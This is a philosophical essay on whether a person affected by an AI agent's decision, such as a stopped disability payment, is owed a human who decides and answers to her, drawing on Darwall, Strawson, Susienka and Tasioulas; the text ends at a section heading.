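# Answerability and moral address when a machine decides about a person

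## A benefit stopped by an AI agent, and four people who might answer for it

In moral philosophy, a person is answerable for an action when others can legitimately demand their reasons for it. Such a demand is a form of moral address, which means making a moral claim on someone directly by questioning them, demanding something of them, blaming them or forgiving them. Some philosophers argue that respect for persons depends on moral address. On their view, an official or employer who settles a matter in someone's life must be open to that person's questions and complaints, even when the outcome is correct.

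The argument becomes hard to apply when an AI agent does the work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps itself, with limited human direction. It can end a payment or reject an application before any human has looked at the case. A human may still answer for the outcome afterwards, but whether that is enough is disputed.

### Ana's payment

Ana lives on a monthly disability payment. One month an AI agent at the benefits office opens her records, requests a bank statement, reads it, and ends the payment. She learns of this by letter.

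In version A, the agent misreads a hospital stay as an unexplained absence, which ends the payment under the rules. In version B, the agent applies the rules correctly. Ana's savings are above the limit, and a careful official with the same file would also have stopped the payment.

Ana will probably want to know what happened, and a list of the files the agent opened would show her that. She may also want to hear the reasons, which the list would not give her. She may want to object. In version A she could correct a fact, and in version B, where she has no fact to correct, she could still protest that the savings limit is too low for someone with her costs. She may want to blame someone or get an apology. If an apology comes, she may want to be able to forgive, which is difficult when nobody admits the wrong.

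Wanting these things does not by itself give Ana a claim to them. Philosophers use "standing" to mean the authority to make a particular claim on someone, such as a demand for reasons. A neighbour who has heard about the letter may be as curious as Ana, but he has no right to an explanation from the office.

Four people might respond to Ana about the stopped benefit. Each is an answerer, meaning a human who responds to the affected person for a decision, whether or not they made it. The signer approved the stop as one item in a long queue and formed no view of Ana's case. The reviewer had no part in stopping the payment, but will examine the file if Ana asks and can reverse the outcome. The rule-setter fixed the agent's goals and limits beforehand and never saw the case. The representative speaks for the office, but neither set the limits nor handled the file. An office may have all four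 or only one of them. People disagree, most of all about the signer, over whether any of the four also counts as the decider, meaning whoever or whatever settles the outcome in the particular case.

### Causing, answering, blame and liability

Everyday talk of "being responsible" combines several things that are separate in Ana's case. The simplest is causing an outcome. In version A, the payment stopped because the agent misread an entry, but also because the hospital recorded the stay in a certain format, someone at the office bought the software, and Ana fell ill. Her illness was one of the causes, but she owes nobody a justification for it.

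In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), the philosopher Angela Smith holds that to be morally responsible for something is to be "open, in principle, to demands for justification" regarding it. She thinks such demands make sense only for things that reflect a person's own judgments about what counts as a reason for what. Height doesn't reflect such judgments. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" may want to know the cause, but can't sensibly demand a justification. The judgments need not be conscious. Smith holds people answerable for patterns of awareness and many unintentional omissions, because what someone fails to notice often shows what she takes to matter. This also bears on officials who let a file pass without noticing a problem.

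Because Smith's definition says "in principle", a person can be answerable even if nobody is in a position to demand an answer legitimately, as long as the demand would make sense. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener adopts this definition in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He also argues, more helpfully for Ana, that the responsible person sometimes has an obligation to reply when asked, particularly by those they have harmed. Kiener distinguishes answering from eyewitness testimony, since an eyewitness gives a detached report of events, while someone who answers has to explain what good they saw in acting as they did. Anyone at the office with access to the agent's log could give Ana a report of events, but that alone would not be an answer in Kiener's sense.

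David Shoemaker thinks answerability is only part of moral responsibility. His *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility. Attributability, which matters less here, concerns what conduct reveals about someone's character. An answerable person is open to assessment of the reasons she took to justify her action. An accountable person is open to sanction for flouting the demands that define a relationship, whether by expressed resentment, public shaming or something worse.

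Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a married couple. Every anniversary George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her hints, until she gives up in disappointment. In another version, she finds proof that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the disappointed Martha holds George answerable and the furious Martha holds him accountable. Smith objects that if Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations and asked George why he bothers, nothing about him or his conduct would have changed, so her outburst could not have turned one kind of responsibility into another. Smith thinks the affairs are just a more serious failure.

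Shoemaker later drew the distinction differently in *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to Talbert's (2016) review, answerability in that book concerns the quality of a person's judgment, and the apt question is why they did this instead of something else. Accountability concerns the quality of their regard for others. The apt response to poor regard is a form of anger that demands acknowledgment, and only someone capable of empathy can respond to that demand. A person who weighs reasons competently but has impaired empathy could then be answerable without being accountable.

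Smith may well be right that a single capacity underlies both, but the demands still differ, and Ana could make either. She could ask why the office counted a hospital stay as an absence, or whether anyone there considered how she would pay her rent. An official might answer the first question well and have no answer to the second.

A person can owe an answer without being blameworthy, that is, a fitting target of blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of reply that keep blame away, and a person who has neither is open to blame. In a justification, the person denies that there was any fault. An official in version B could point to the savings limit and maintain that stopping the benefit was right. In an excuse, the person admits the fault but explains why blame would be unfair. Someone in version A might admit the error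 but add that the hospital had changed its codes without notice, so nobody at the office could have known.

Legal liability is also separate. Kiener notes that under strict liability, a court can convict people or make them pay whatever their state of mind, even if they prove they took care. Smith likewise treats legal responsibility as a conception with its own conditions. A tribunal might therefore order the office to pay Ana her arrears in version A although no individual there deserves reproach. She might still not know why her payments stopped.

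### Resentment and the detached view

*Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture by the philosopher Peter Strawson on whether people could still be morally responsible if determinism were true, gives the classic account of what it is like to blame someone. Strawson focuses on the feelings of people who deal with one another directly, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings, rather than on punishment and official condemnation. Philosophers call these feelings the reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good or ill will we see in how other people act. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, Strawson observes, it may hurt just as much as if he did it in contempt, but I shall resent the contempt in a way that I do not resent the accident. Ana loses the same sum whatever led to the stop, but how much she resents it will depend on what she believes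 led to it.

His account of forgiveness follows from this. To ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's conduct showed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly to repudiate that attitude. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. Ana's wish to be able to forgive is therefore demanding, because it requires someone who has such an attitude to repudiate.

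Strawson sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. Someone who says "He didn't mean to" or "He hadn't realized" is asking the injured person to see this one injury differently, while still treating the person who caused it as a responsible adult. Someone who makes a plea such as "He's only a child" is asking her to see the person himself differently. This invites what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which she sees him as someone to manage, handle, cure or train. She can still fight him, talk to him or even negotiate with him, but she can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

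Strawson was writing about attitudes between human beings. People easily take something like the objective attitude to a faulty lift, and Ana may come to see the agent the same way, as an obstacle to get around by sending the form again with different wording. The office can also take that attitude to Ana. Strawson says it can include seeing a person as "an object of social policy". He adds that we can take it towards normal adults, as an aid to policy or as a refuge from the strains of involvement, and a benefits office with a long queue has both motives.

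Talbert, however, objects to Shoemaker that we blame the dead, and hardened wrongdoers whom we never expect to listen, and that our anger at them still seems apt. If he is right, Ana might have good reason for anger that no reply could address, and the lack of a reply would not show that her anger was misplaced.

### What automated systems decide in 2026

Software that ends benefits is older than AI agents. *The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes a case in Indiana that is close to version A. The state's automated system cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, for missing an appointment while she was in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died. The piece also describes Robert Austin, a father in Texas who was living in his car with his daughter when an automated system wrongly denied them food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance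 for people on low incomes. None of his calls reached anyone who could explain the decision or take responsibility for it.

According to official accounts, most of the newer AI tools do not make the decisions themselves. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. The states have a financial motive, because a new federal law will eventually make most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more bear part of the cost of the benefits, and the national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. States are spending millions of dollars on such systems without prior testing, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is trialling a model that picks out welfare claims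 for review. The department says its staff will always make the decision, but it has refused to disclose some of the selection criteria, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In health insurance, The Contrarian describes a programme named WISeR, which has screened certain services that doctors order for Medicare patients in six US states since January 2026. Its contractors earn their fees from the savings that denials produce.

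Agents that carry out the work themselves are also arriving. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes them taking on permits, benefits claims and document validation. Ana's case therefore goes somewhat beyond the AI deployments that public bodies describe, though hardly beyond what Indiana's older software did. The case is not specific to benefits, since a job applicant whom an agent turned down, or a driver whom it dismissed, could want everything that Ana wants.

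New Zealand provides an example of a representative having to respond. In 2026 a new law required some people on benefits to reconfirm their circumstances every year, the paperwork swamped the ministry, and some of them wrongly lost payments. The cause was a backlog, not an AI agent, although an opposition politician had raised automated decision-making in Parliament. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that when a member asked whether the policy had wrongly cut anyone's main benefit, the responsible minister, Louise Upston, first answered "No", then "Possibly", and later said that it should not have happened. The ministry apologised and repaid the money, but could not say how many people it had affected.

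When software only flags a case, there is an obvious moment when an official decides. An agent that handles the whole case leaves fewer such moments. Baum and colleagues describe AI agents as producing streams of tiny, low-stakes actions whose combined effect can be severe. In their example, an agent managing a professor's correspondence declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and by the end of the week most of the refusals have gone to students who needed supervision. No single refusal would have alerted anyone. Baum and colleagues argue that checking every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while checking only the overall pattern is too coarse to prevent the harm. They want a human to set the agent's purposes and limits in advance, along with the conditions under which it must hand a case back, and to revise them after inspecting what it did.

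Ana's file shows the difficulty on a small scale. The agent opens a record, sorts a run of dates, asks for a statement, compares figures, drafts a letter and stops a payment. In version A, sorting the dates does the damage. That step looks like filing, but it fixes the outcome before the file reaches any point that people would call a decision. Baum and colleagues reason from how such agents work and don't count how often this happens in real offices, but their reasoning is hard to fault.

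It also leads to what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Kiener defines this as a situation in which no one is morally responsible for a harm that AI caused, because no one seems to have had the control or foresight that responsibility requires. He denies that AI creates such gaps, since he thinks people can owe an answer for a harm without having been at fault. But finding someone responsible would settle only part of Ana's complaint. A responsibility gap involves a harm for which someone should be responsible, and in version B the office applied its rules correctly. Ana may still believe that she should have been able to put her case to somebody.

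Whether she is right depends on what respect requires. Much of the argument goes back to the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who ties respect for persons to their authority to make demands of one another. On a strict interpretation, the decider reading, the decider itself must be open to moral address. On a weaker one, the answerer reading, it is enough that some person is open to moral address about the decision. The signer, the reviewer, the rule-setter and the representative could each write back to Ana, and the question is whether a reply from one of them would give her what the office owed her.

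## Darwall's account of moral address and respect

People often say that everyone deserves equal respect, and also that some people deserve more respect than others. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Darwall argued that both can be true because the word covers two different attitudes. Appraisal respect is esteem for merit. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as appraising people, for example their skill or accomplishments, against a standard of excellence. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact when deciding how to act. Everyone has an equal claim to recognition respect as a person. An official who thinks Ana manages her money badly may have little appraisal respect for her, but he still owes her recognition respect.

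*The Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2006) argues that respecting a person means taking into account her authority to make claims and demands on others. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) contrasts respect for law, which involves recognising an authority, with a boxer's respect for his opponent's left jab, which leads him to fight differently. An official could allow for Ana in the boxer's way, for example by wording the letter so that she is less likely to appeal, without respecting her as a person.

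### Two reasons to get off someone's foot

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. Darwall compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain and to want it to stop. He would then regard your pain as a bad state of the world, which anyone who can end it has a reason to end. He has that reason only because he happens to be well placed to act. You might not need to speak, since a grimace or a whimper could be enough.

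You could instead demand that he move, either as the person whose foot it is, as a member of the moral community, whose members hold one another responsible for such things, or as both. Your demand gives him a reason that he can sensibly accept only if he accepts your authority to make the demand. He must then also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that exists because one person has the authority to demand something of another.

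The name comes from the "you" of direct speech. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, Darwall uses the conversation itself as his example. The interviewer's question gives him some reason to answer, and in asking it the interviewer presupposes a standing to ask. If Ana writes to the office to ask why her payment stopped, she presupposes the same thing.

The two reasons usually favour the same action, but not always. If the man could spare two strangers the same pain by staying where he is, the badness of pain would favour staying. Your demand that he move would still stand, because it concerns what he is doing to you.

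Darwall also describes a more unusual character, who carefully avoids stepping on your feet and may even treat this as more important than anything else, but who denies that anyone has the authority to demand it of him. He thinks he answers to nobody, not even God. Darwall argues that he still fails to respect you as a person, because he does not recognise your authority, as a person, to demand anything of him. He also cannot consistently believe that you have a right to his care, or that he is morally obligated to take it. A benefits office would resemble him if it calculated every payment correctly but regarded no claimant as entitled to ask about the result. This is the part of Darwall's theory that could help Ana in version B, where the agent made no mistake.

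### Four notions that depend on one another

Darwall defines his central notions through each other. Slightly simplified, the definitions in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* are these:

- Someone has practical authority over another person if that person has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and is responsible to her for complying.
- A person is responsible, or accountable, to someone who has the authority to make valid demands that give him such a reason.
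- A demand is valid if it falls within the authority of the person who makes it, so that the other person has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to her for doing so.
- A second-personal reason is one that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand with which the person is accountable for complying.

Darwall's standard illustration is a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, if the order is valid, a private who ignores it not only makes a mistake but in some sense wrongs the sergeant, because his reason to obey comes from her authority and not from the value of any outcome.

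Each notion depends on the other three. Without the sergeant's authority, her words might frighten the private, but they would not be a valid demand and he would owe her nothing. Without accountability, her order would only be advice, which he might be foolish to ignore but which she could not hold him to. The push-ups might still be good for his fitness, but that is a reason to do them whether or not she speaks. And if no demand were valid, he would have nothing to be accountable for.

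Darwall concludes from this circle that no argument starting only from facts about how good the world would be can establish that someone has a moral obligation or a right, because none of the four notions appears in its premises. He does not think this refutes utilitarianism, but he thinks utilitarians must argue from assumptions about what people have the authority to demand of one another.

But because the four definitions depend on one another, they cannot show that anyone has this authority. A sceptic could accept all four and still deny that any demand has ever been valid. To answer the sceptic, Darwall turns to what people take for granted whenever they make a demand.

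### What a demand takes for granted

When you demand that someone get off your foot and mean to hold him responsible for doing so, you assume that he can recognise your authority to make the demand, comply for that reason, and hold himself responsible if he fails. Darwall calls this ability second-personal competence. He asks how anyone could hold a person responsible for acting on reasons that he could not appreciate even when someone pointed them out. By contrast, you can believe that a sick man has good reason to take his medicine, and tell him "Trust me", without supposing that he can see the reason.

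The requirement explains why, as Strawson observed, "He's only a child" changes how one sees the person as well as the injury. *Bipolar Obligation* (Darwall, 2013) makes the same point with a phrase from the philosopher Gary Watson, who calls the assumption of competence a "constraint on moral address". The constraint would also apply to anyone who tried to blame an AI agent.

Darwall thinks competence leads to equality, and he uses the sergeant again to argue for this. She outranks the private, but her order differs from a threat because she expects him to comply by accepting her authority. Suppose she suspects that he is about to disobey and reminds him that she may put him in detention. This is notice of a legitimate sanction if she has the right to detain him, and coercion if she doesn't. She can draw this distinction only if she thinks of him as someone it would be wrong simply to coerce.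 She must also assume that if he disobeys without excuse, he could see for himself that he is to blame. So she attributes to him an authority that she also has, that of a free and rational person to hold himself to account.

From this Darwall concludes that any genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it in a way consistent with their equal standing as persons. He conjectures that this also holds for political and legal authority. If he is right, Ana's protest against the savings limit in version B deserves a serious reply, because the office's authority over her depends on whether someone could justify the limit to her as an equal. But Darwall does not require the justification to come from the official who applied the limit.

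### Why useful blame may still be unjustified

Darwall thinks the good that blame often does is the wrong kind of reason for blaming someone. If the head of the benefits office blamed a clerk for version A, the other clerks might check their files more carefully. That would make the blame useful, but it would not show that the clerk is to blame or that anyone has the authority to hold him responsible. A reason of the right kind would be that he did something wrong and had no excuse. Similarly, if a belief would cheer someone up, that is a reason to wish she held it, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

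Strawson objected to philosophers who defended praise and blame by their effects on behaviour, and Darwall extends the objection to punishment. He argues that deterrence cannot by itself give a court the authority to punish. Neither can the retributive thought that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing, because a response can be fitting without anyone having the authority to make it. Darwall requires reasons that the offender could reasonably accept as making the punishment legitimate. Consequences still count, but only as part of the case for what people may demand of one another. For instance, people may demand that nobody do a certain act partly because it injures others.

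Darwall also uses the point against T. M. Scanlon, who holds that morality depends on what people can justify to one another. Scanlon came to explain the force of justifiability by the value of relations of mutual respect, as in friendship. In *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) objects that this value is again a reason of the wrong kind, because a relation may be worth having even if no one owes it.

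Arguments about automated decisions therefore have to meet a demanding standard. If a benefits office found that claimants who receive an apology trust it more and appeal less, it would have a good reason to send apologies, but the finding would not show that the office owed Ana one.

### Who may complain and who may blame

When someone breaks a promise, anyone who hears of it may think he acted wrongly, but only the person he made it to could have released him beforehand, and only she can ask for an apology or decide whether to forgive him. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall calls this her individual authority. She has it because the promiser had a duty to her in particular, and she can use it or not as she chooses. Darwall contrasts it with representative authority, which everyone, including the wrongdoer, has as a member of the moral community, and which allows anyone to hold anyone else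 accountable for doing wrong.

Forgiveness and apology show the difference most clearly. A victim's close relatives may have some standing to forgive, but not the same standing as the victim. An apology needs an addressee with the authority to accept or refuse it, so Darwall says that a victim who finds sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary, addressed to nobody, has not found an apology. He sees the same division in law. An injured person decides whether to sue for damages, and the state generally cannot sue for her if she chooses not to. The public's representatives decide whether to bring a criminal prosecution, even when she is the victim.

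Darwall uses "blame" for an attitude that fits any unexcused wrong, whoever feels it. A stranger who reads about the wrong in a newspaper can blame the offender as fittingly as the victim can, and the offender can blame himself, which is what guilt is. But Darwall says in *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* that nobody can complain to himself in the relevant sense, because a complaint is an act addressed to someone else. He adds that people who have the standing to blame someone inwardly do not always have the standing to do so in public, where victims may have more standing than others.

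Ana's neighbour could therefore rightly blame the office for version A, but he could not accept its apology or forgive it on her behalf. If nobody was at fault, Ana might still have a claim to her arrears, but on Darwall's view resentment would be unwarranted.

Darwall also thinks a wrongdoer must do more than listen to a complaint. He imagines Robert Mugabe, the former ruler of Zimbabwe, hearing complaints from his victims. Mugabe could let them speak, and even bear the consequences of their anger, without accepting that they were right. To acknowledge their complaints, he would have to accept that his conduct was culpable and convey this to them. On this view, if the office had wronged Ana, a polite hearing or a letter noting her concerns would not be enough.

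### Korsgaard's objections

The journal *Ethics* held a symposium on the book, and Darwall responded to its three commentators in *Reply to Korsgaard, Wallace, and Watson* (2007). Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, objects to the foundations of Darwall's account but thinks the idea of a second-personal reason is an advance. It captures the difference between owing something to a person and merely having a duty to treat something in a certain way, as one might have towards a work of art in one's care.

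Darwall holds that people discover their power to bind themselves by responding to one another's demands. Korsgaard thinks the discovery comes earlier, when someone notices that she is tempted to do something and asks whether she should. In answering, she lays down a law for herself and becomes accountable to herself for keeping it. Korsgaard adds that one can address a demand to someone only by assuming that he can already bind himself, so this power seems more basic. She concedes that authority over oneself would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, and that explaining how I could owe it to you takes a second-personal reason. The dispute makes little difference for Ana, since on both views other people can owe her something.

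Her objection to the sergeant argument is more damaging. A commander and a soldier might both believe that it is simply good for inferiors to obey superiors, and that rank by itself warrants command, submission and accountability. The commander gives orders and the soldier accepts them as reasons, yet neither seems to assume that they are equals. Darwall may answer that the goodness of a state of affairs does not entitle anyone to make demands, but these two think that rank does. He can still insist that the soldier must be able to hold himself to the order, but that may show only that the soldier can hold himself to account as a subordinate, which is much less than equality.

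Korsgaard also asks why anyone has to make or accept demands at all, since someone might never resent anything or hold anybody responsible. Darwall admits in the book that such a person would not be incoherent, but he points out that it is hard to live that way, since even Stalin felt resentment and offered rationalisations. He also argues that such a person would overlook reasons that apply to him, because nobody's disrespect can remove another person's dignity. Korsgaard replies that a person without a reason to take up this standpoint might never find out what he was missing.

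If her objection succeeds, Darwall's argument cannot apply to someone who makes no demands, though it can still apply to a benefits office. The office tells claimants to report changes, send bank statements and meet deadlines, and penalises them when they don't. An institution that holds people responsible in this way can hardly refuse them the standing that, on Darwall's view, its demands presuppose.

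### Obligations that nobody has demanded

A sergeant creates a reason by ordering a private to do push-ups, and the private has no duty to do them until she gives the order. Moral obligations don't seem to work like that. A man should keep off your foot even before you have said anything, and he should keep off the foot of someone who is asleep. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* presents this as a kind of paradox in Darwall's theory, which holds both that a demand gives people reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way.

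R. Jay Wallace raised a related worry in the symposium. When he feels indignant about Mugabe's treatment of dissidents, he assumes that Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but he does not think this reason came from his own authority to demand it. If anyone's authority is involved, it is the dissidents'. Wallace suggests that the obligation one person owes to another is the basic notion, and that Darwall's talk of authority and demands makes sense only where there is such an obligation.

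Darwall agrees that a right exists whether or not anyone claims it. Otherwise you would have no right against people stepping on your foot until you told them not to. He also agrees that no individual creates a moral requirement by blaming someone. He thinks that a person who blames adds her voice to a demand that the moral community already makes of everyone. He argues that the alternatives are worse, because blaming Mugabe would then either merely inform him that a standard exists, which seems too weak, or push him without any claim to legitimacy, which makes it a kind of force.

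This avoids the absurd result but weakens the comparison with orders. The moral community never meets or issues anything, so saying that it "already makes" a demand seems to mean only that anyone would be entitled to make it. That may be enough for Darwall's purposes. On this reading, Ana would have had a claim against the office from the moment the agent misread her hospital stay, before the letter reached her.

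Darwall later argued, against Wallace's suggestion, that obligations owed to particular people cannot be the whole of morality. Suppose I have made promises to two people and can keep only one. I owe each of them what I promised, but the fact that one promise matters more is not something I owe to either. On my way to keep that promise, I find an accident victim who will die unless I give him a kidney. I can donate and break the promise without acting wrongly, but I would not wrong the victim by refusing, because nobody could reasonably demand a kidney of me. But I would wrong a child drowning in a shallow pool by walking past, since saving her would only ruin my shoes. Darwall thinks we can explain these verdicts only by asking what would be wrong overall, which for him means what would be blameworthy without an excuse. The cases do show that we need some notion of what is wrong overall,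 but it is harder to settle from them whether that notion has to rest on the community's authority to make demands.

### Accountability and delegation

Darwall's theory concerns what people may demand of one another and how they may hold one another to it. It does not require people to carry out every step of their duties themselves. If the office owes Ana a monthly payment, it can pay her through a bank's software. When the software fails, the office still owes her the money, and she complains to the office. Likewise, under this theory, version A gives her a claim against whoever had the duty to assess her case properly, even if an AI agent did the assessing.

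The theory therefore fits the answerer reading fairly easily. A defender of the decider reading needs a further premise, that the office owes Ana, among other things, a decider she can address. Darwall's account of orders could suggest this premise. Whoever gives an order addresses someone and has to regard her as able to accept or dispute its authority. If ending a benefit is an act of authority over Ana in this sense, perhaps only someone capable of regarding her that way should do it. If it is closer to a calculation under rules that other people made and must defend, the office could leave the calculation to a machine and still owe Ana a defence of the rules.

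## The argument that a machine should not be the one who decides

Someone who thinks that the office owes Ana a decider she can address could defend that claim with an argument in five steps:

1. A person has the standing to demand that those who exercise power over her answer to her for it.
2. To decide a weighty matter about someone is to exercise power over her.
3. Respecting that standing requires that she can morally address the decider.
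4. Nobody can morally address a machine.
5. So a machine that decides a weighty matter about a person fails to respect her.

Step 5 sounds odd, because something that cannot respect anyone cannot fail to do so in the way an official can. But the charge is against the people who use the machine. If the argument works, the office fails to respect Ana by letting an agent decide whether she keeps her payment.

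Step 4 is open to dispute, but we can assume it for now. Most of the difficulty is in step 3. On the decider reading, Ana must be able to address whoever or whatever decided her case. If the agent decided it, the office has failed her, whatever it does afterwards. On the answerer reading, she must be able to address some person about the decision. Step 5 then does not follow, because a reviewer or representative could be that person even if nobody could ever address the agent.

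Some automated systems are still wrong on the answerer reading. Robert Austin, the Texan father whose calls reached nobody who could explain why he had lost his food stamps, had no answerer. But only the decider reading rules out a machine for which a human answers. The ambiguity can make the argument look better than it is. Step 3 is easiest to accept in its weaker form, since hardly anyone thinks an office may stop a payment and then refuse to discuss it, but the conclusion needs the stronger form.

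Neither reading rules out using AI. An official who reads the agent's summary, checks the dates and makes up her own mind is still the one who decides.

### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka comes close to defending the decider reading outright. She argues that in some cases a machine's decision would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed that it was right. Her objection would still apply if engineers removed every bias and error.

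Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors. She argues that someone who faces life in prison, or who cannot get a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life. She chooses these cases because judges and doctors already have duties to the individuals in front of them. She separates them from autonomous weapons and driverless cars, where there is often no time for a human to step in and no such relationship between the parties.

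Susienka holds that bearing the moral weight of a decision means endorsing it for a particular person and acting on it, knowing what it will do to that person's life. A judge who reads out a sentence that a machine has calculated has not done this. Bearing the weight is also partly a matter of feeling. People who make such decisions often find them heavy even when they are right, and Susienka thinks we would have reason to worry about a judge who did not feel this way.

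She distinguishes the loss from a responsibility gap. In her examples, everyone knows whose job it was to decide, and the outcome may be correct, but the judge or doctor has still not taken up the decision.

Susienka says that a person does not receive recognition respect, in Darwall's sense, when a machine decides about them. She asks for more than Darwall does, since an official can give someone's status its proper weight without being moved. Susienka also wants someone who shares the person's vulnerability to see them as an equal. She considers the reply that an unbiased AI court would treat everybody equally, and answers that it would treat everybody the same without recognising anyone.

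A weaker supporting argument of Susienka's is that a machine would judge her by her postcode or her parents' conduct, when she deserves a judgment about her own case. This is a fair complaint about systems that predict behaviour from statistics, but in version B the agent compared Ana's own savings with a limit. Susienka also overstates the point when she says probability tells us nothing about any individual case. A doctor who learns that nine in ten patients like hers die without an operation has learned something about how to treat her own patient.

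The other half of her argument is about the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when people lose the sense that they are responsible for their society. An official who applies the savings limit to one claimant after another may start to ask whether the limit is right. If an agent applies it, nobody at the office has that experience. This seems to me a serious harm, but most of it does not fall on Ana, and it could arise even if every claimant were content.

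### Why a signature would not satisfy her

Susienka considers a compromise in which a human reviews the machine's output, can override it, and signs the decision. She finds this reasonable at first sight but doubts that it would protect the people affected. Overriding the machine takes time, which reduces the savings it was bought to provide. She also quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that the humans involved may become "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car that absorbs a collision, they take the blame for a system they only partly control. Evidence is needed to show how often signers form their own view, but Susienka thinks that even a signer who accepts the blame may not have made the decision their own.

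Four people might answer Ana. The signer fails Susienka's test because he formed no view of the case. The rule-setter never considered Ana, and the representative only reports what happened. The reviewer does consider the case, but only if Ana asks, and only after the payment has stopped. An official who studied the file beforehand and endorsed the stop as her own decision would pass, even if the agent had suggested it. So Susienka supports the decider reading, with a fairly generous view of how a human can become the decider.

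But Susienka's requirement differs from the one in step 3. An official might agonise over Ana's file and then send her an anonymous letter from an address that accepts no replies. He has borne the weight of the decision, but Ana cannot question him. A reviewer with a telephone number may be far easier to address, even though she did not make the decision. Susienka gives a reason for wanting a human to decide, but showing that Ana must also be able to reach that human would need a further argument.

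### Tasioulas on answerability and reciprocity

The philosopher of law John Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks whether AI could replace judges who hear appeals. He grants his opponents a modest idea of the rule of law, in which officials follow clear public rules. He argues that even then, it matters how a decision comes to match the law as well as whether it does.

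Tasioulas's opponents include the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks an AI judge should qualify if its written opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. The opinions would have to offer reasons that support the result, but not explain why the AI reached it. Tasioulas objects that if something else produced the decision, reasons composed afterwards seem valuable but are not. He cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, so its answers could be right almost every time, but for a bad reason.

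This is awkward for the answerer reading. If the representative writes Ana a careful letter about the savings limit, but the agent stopped her payment because of some pattern in her bank transactions, the letter justifies the outcome without telling her why it happened. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly argues against AI judges that even if they accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, their predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The objection loses its force where the agent actually applies written rules and records how it did so. Tasioulas knows this and has a separate argument about such systems.

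The argument starts from a human judge's commitments to follow the law, to make her decisions match it, and to stand by each decision as what the law requires. Because she can make these commitments, she can take responsibility for the decision and the parties can hold her answerable for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value in itself, since a litigant who lost may still value having had a judge who stood behind the ruling.

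He accepts that humans design, train and choose the AI system and can answer for having done so. But he calls this "distal answerability" because it is one step removed from the case. The people who introduced the system answer to everyone it affects as a group, for a scheme whose particular results they often did not foresee, whereas a judge answers to a particular litigant for a particular ruling. Distal answerability describes the position of Ana's rule-setter exactly. It fits the reviewer less well, since a reviewer who confirms the stop after examining the file has made a decision about Ana, though a late one, and can answer for it.

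Tasioulas also values reciprocity, meaning that officials and citizens recognise each other as people guided by reasons. In a trial, the parties argue from the law, and the judge, bound by the same law, can show that she took their arguments into account. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he suggests that this reciprocity would be lost if a robot judge sentenced people, even if the sentences were less biased. He contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters and patients may not care whether the diagnosis comes from a human or a machine.

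In Ana's case, whether her savings exceed the limit is a question of fact, like a diagnosis. Deciding whether to take away the money she lives on is more like sentencing someone, at least where an official has any discretion about when and how to do it. The contrast between diagnosis and sentencing also makes Tasioulas's view somewhat different from Susienka's example of the doctor, though the two are compatible if the machine finds the disease and the doctor takes responsibility for the treatment.

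Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the related argument that a judge should be reciprocally vulnerable to the process and effects of her own decisions, as a human judge is and an AI judge is not. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that this ideal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if officials are more careful with claimants because they could one day need a disability payment themselves, an equally careful AI would do as well. The reply works less well against Tasioulas, who thinks the relationship is valuable apart from its results.

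He makes the clearest case for the decider reading, because he explains what would be missing if the person who answers for a decision had not made it. But he claims only that something valuable would be lost, and says that other benefits may outweigh the loss, which is a weaker claim than step 5. He also admits that real judges often fall short of his ideal (and juries usually give no reasons at all), but holds that a human decider at least might live up to it.

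### Forst, Nagel and Sparrow

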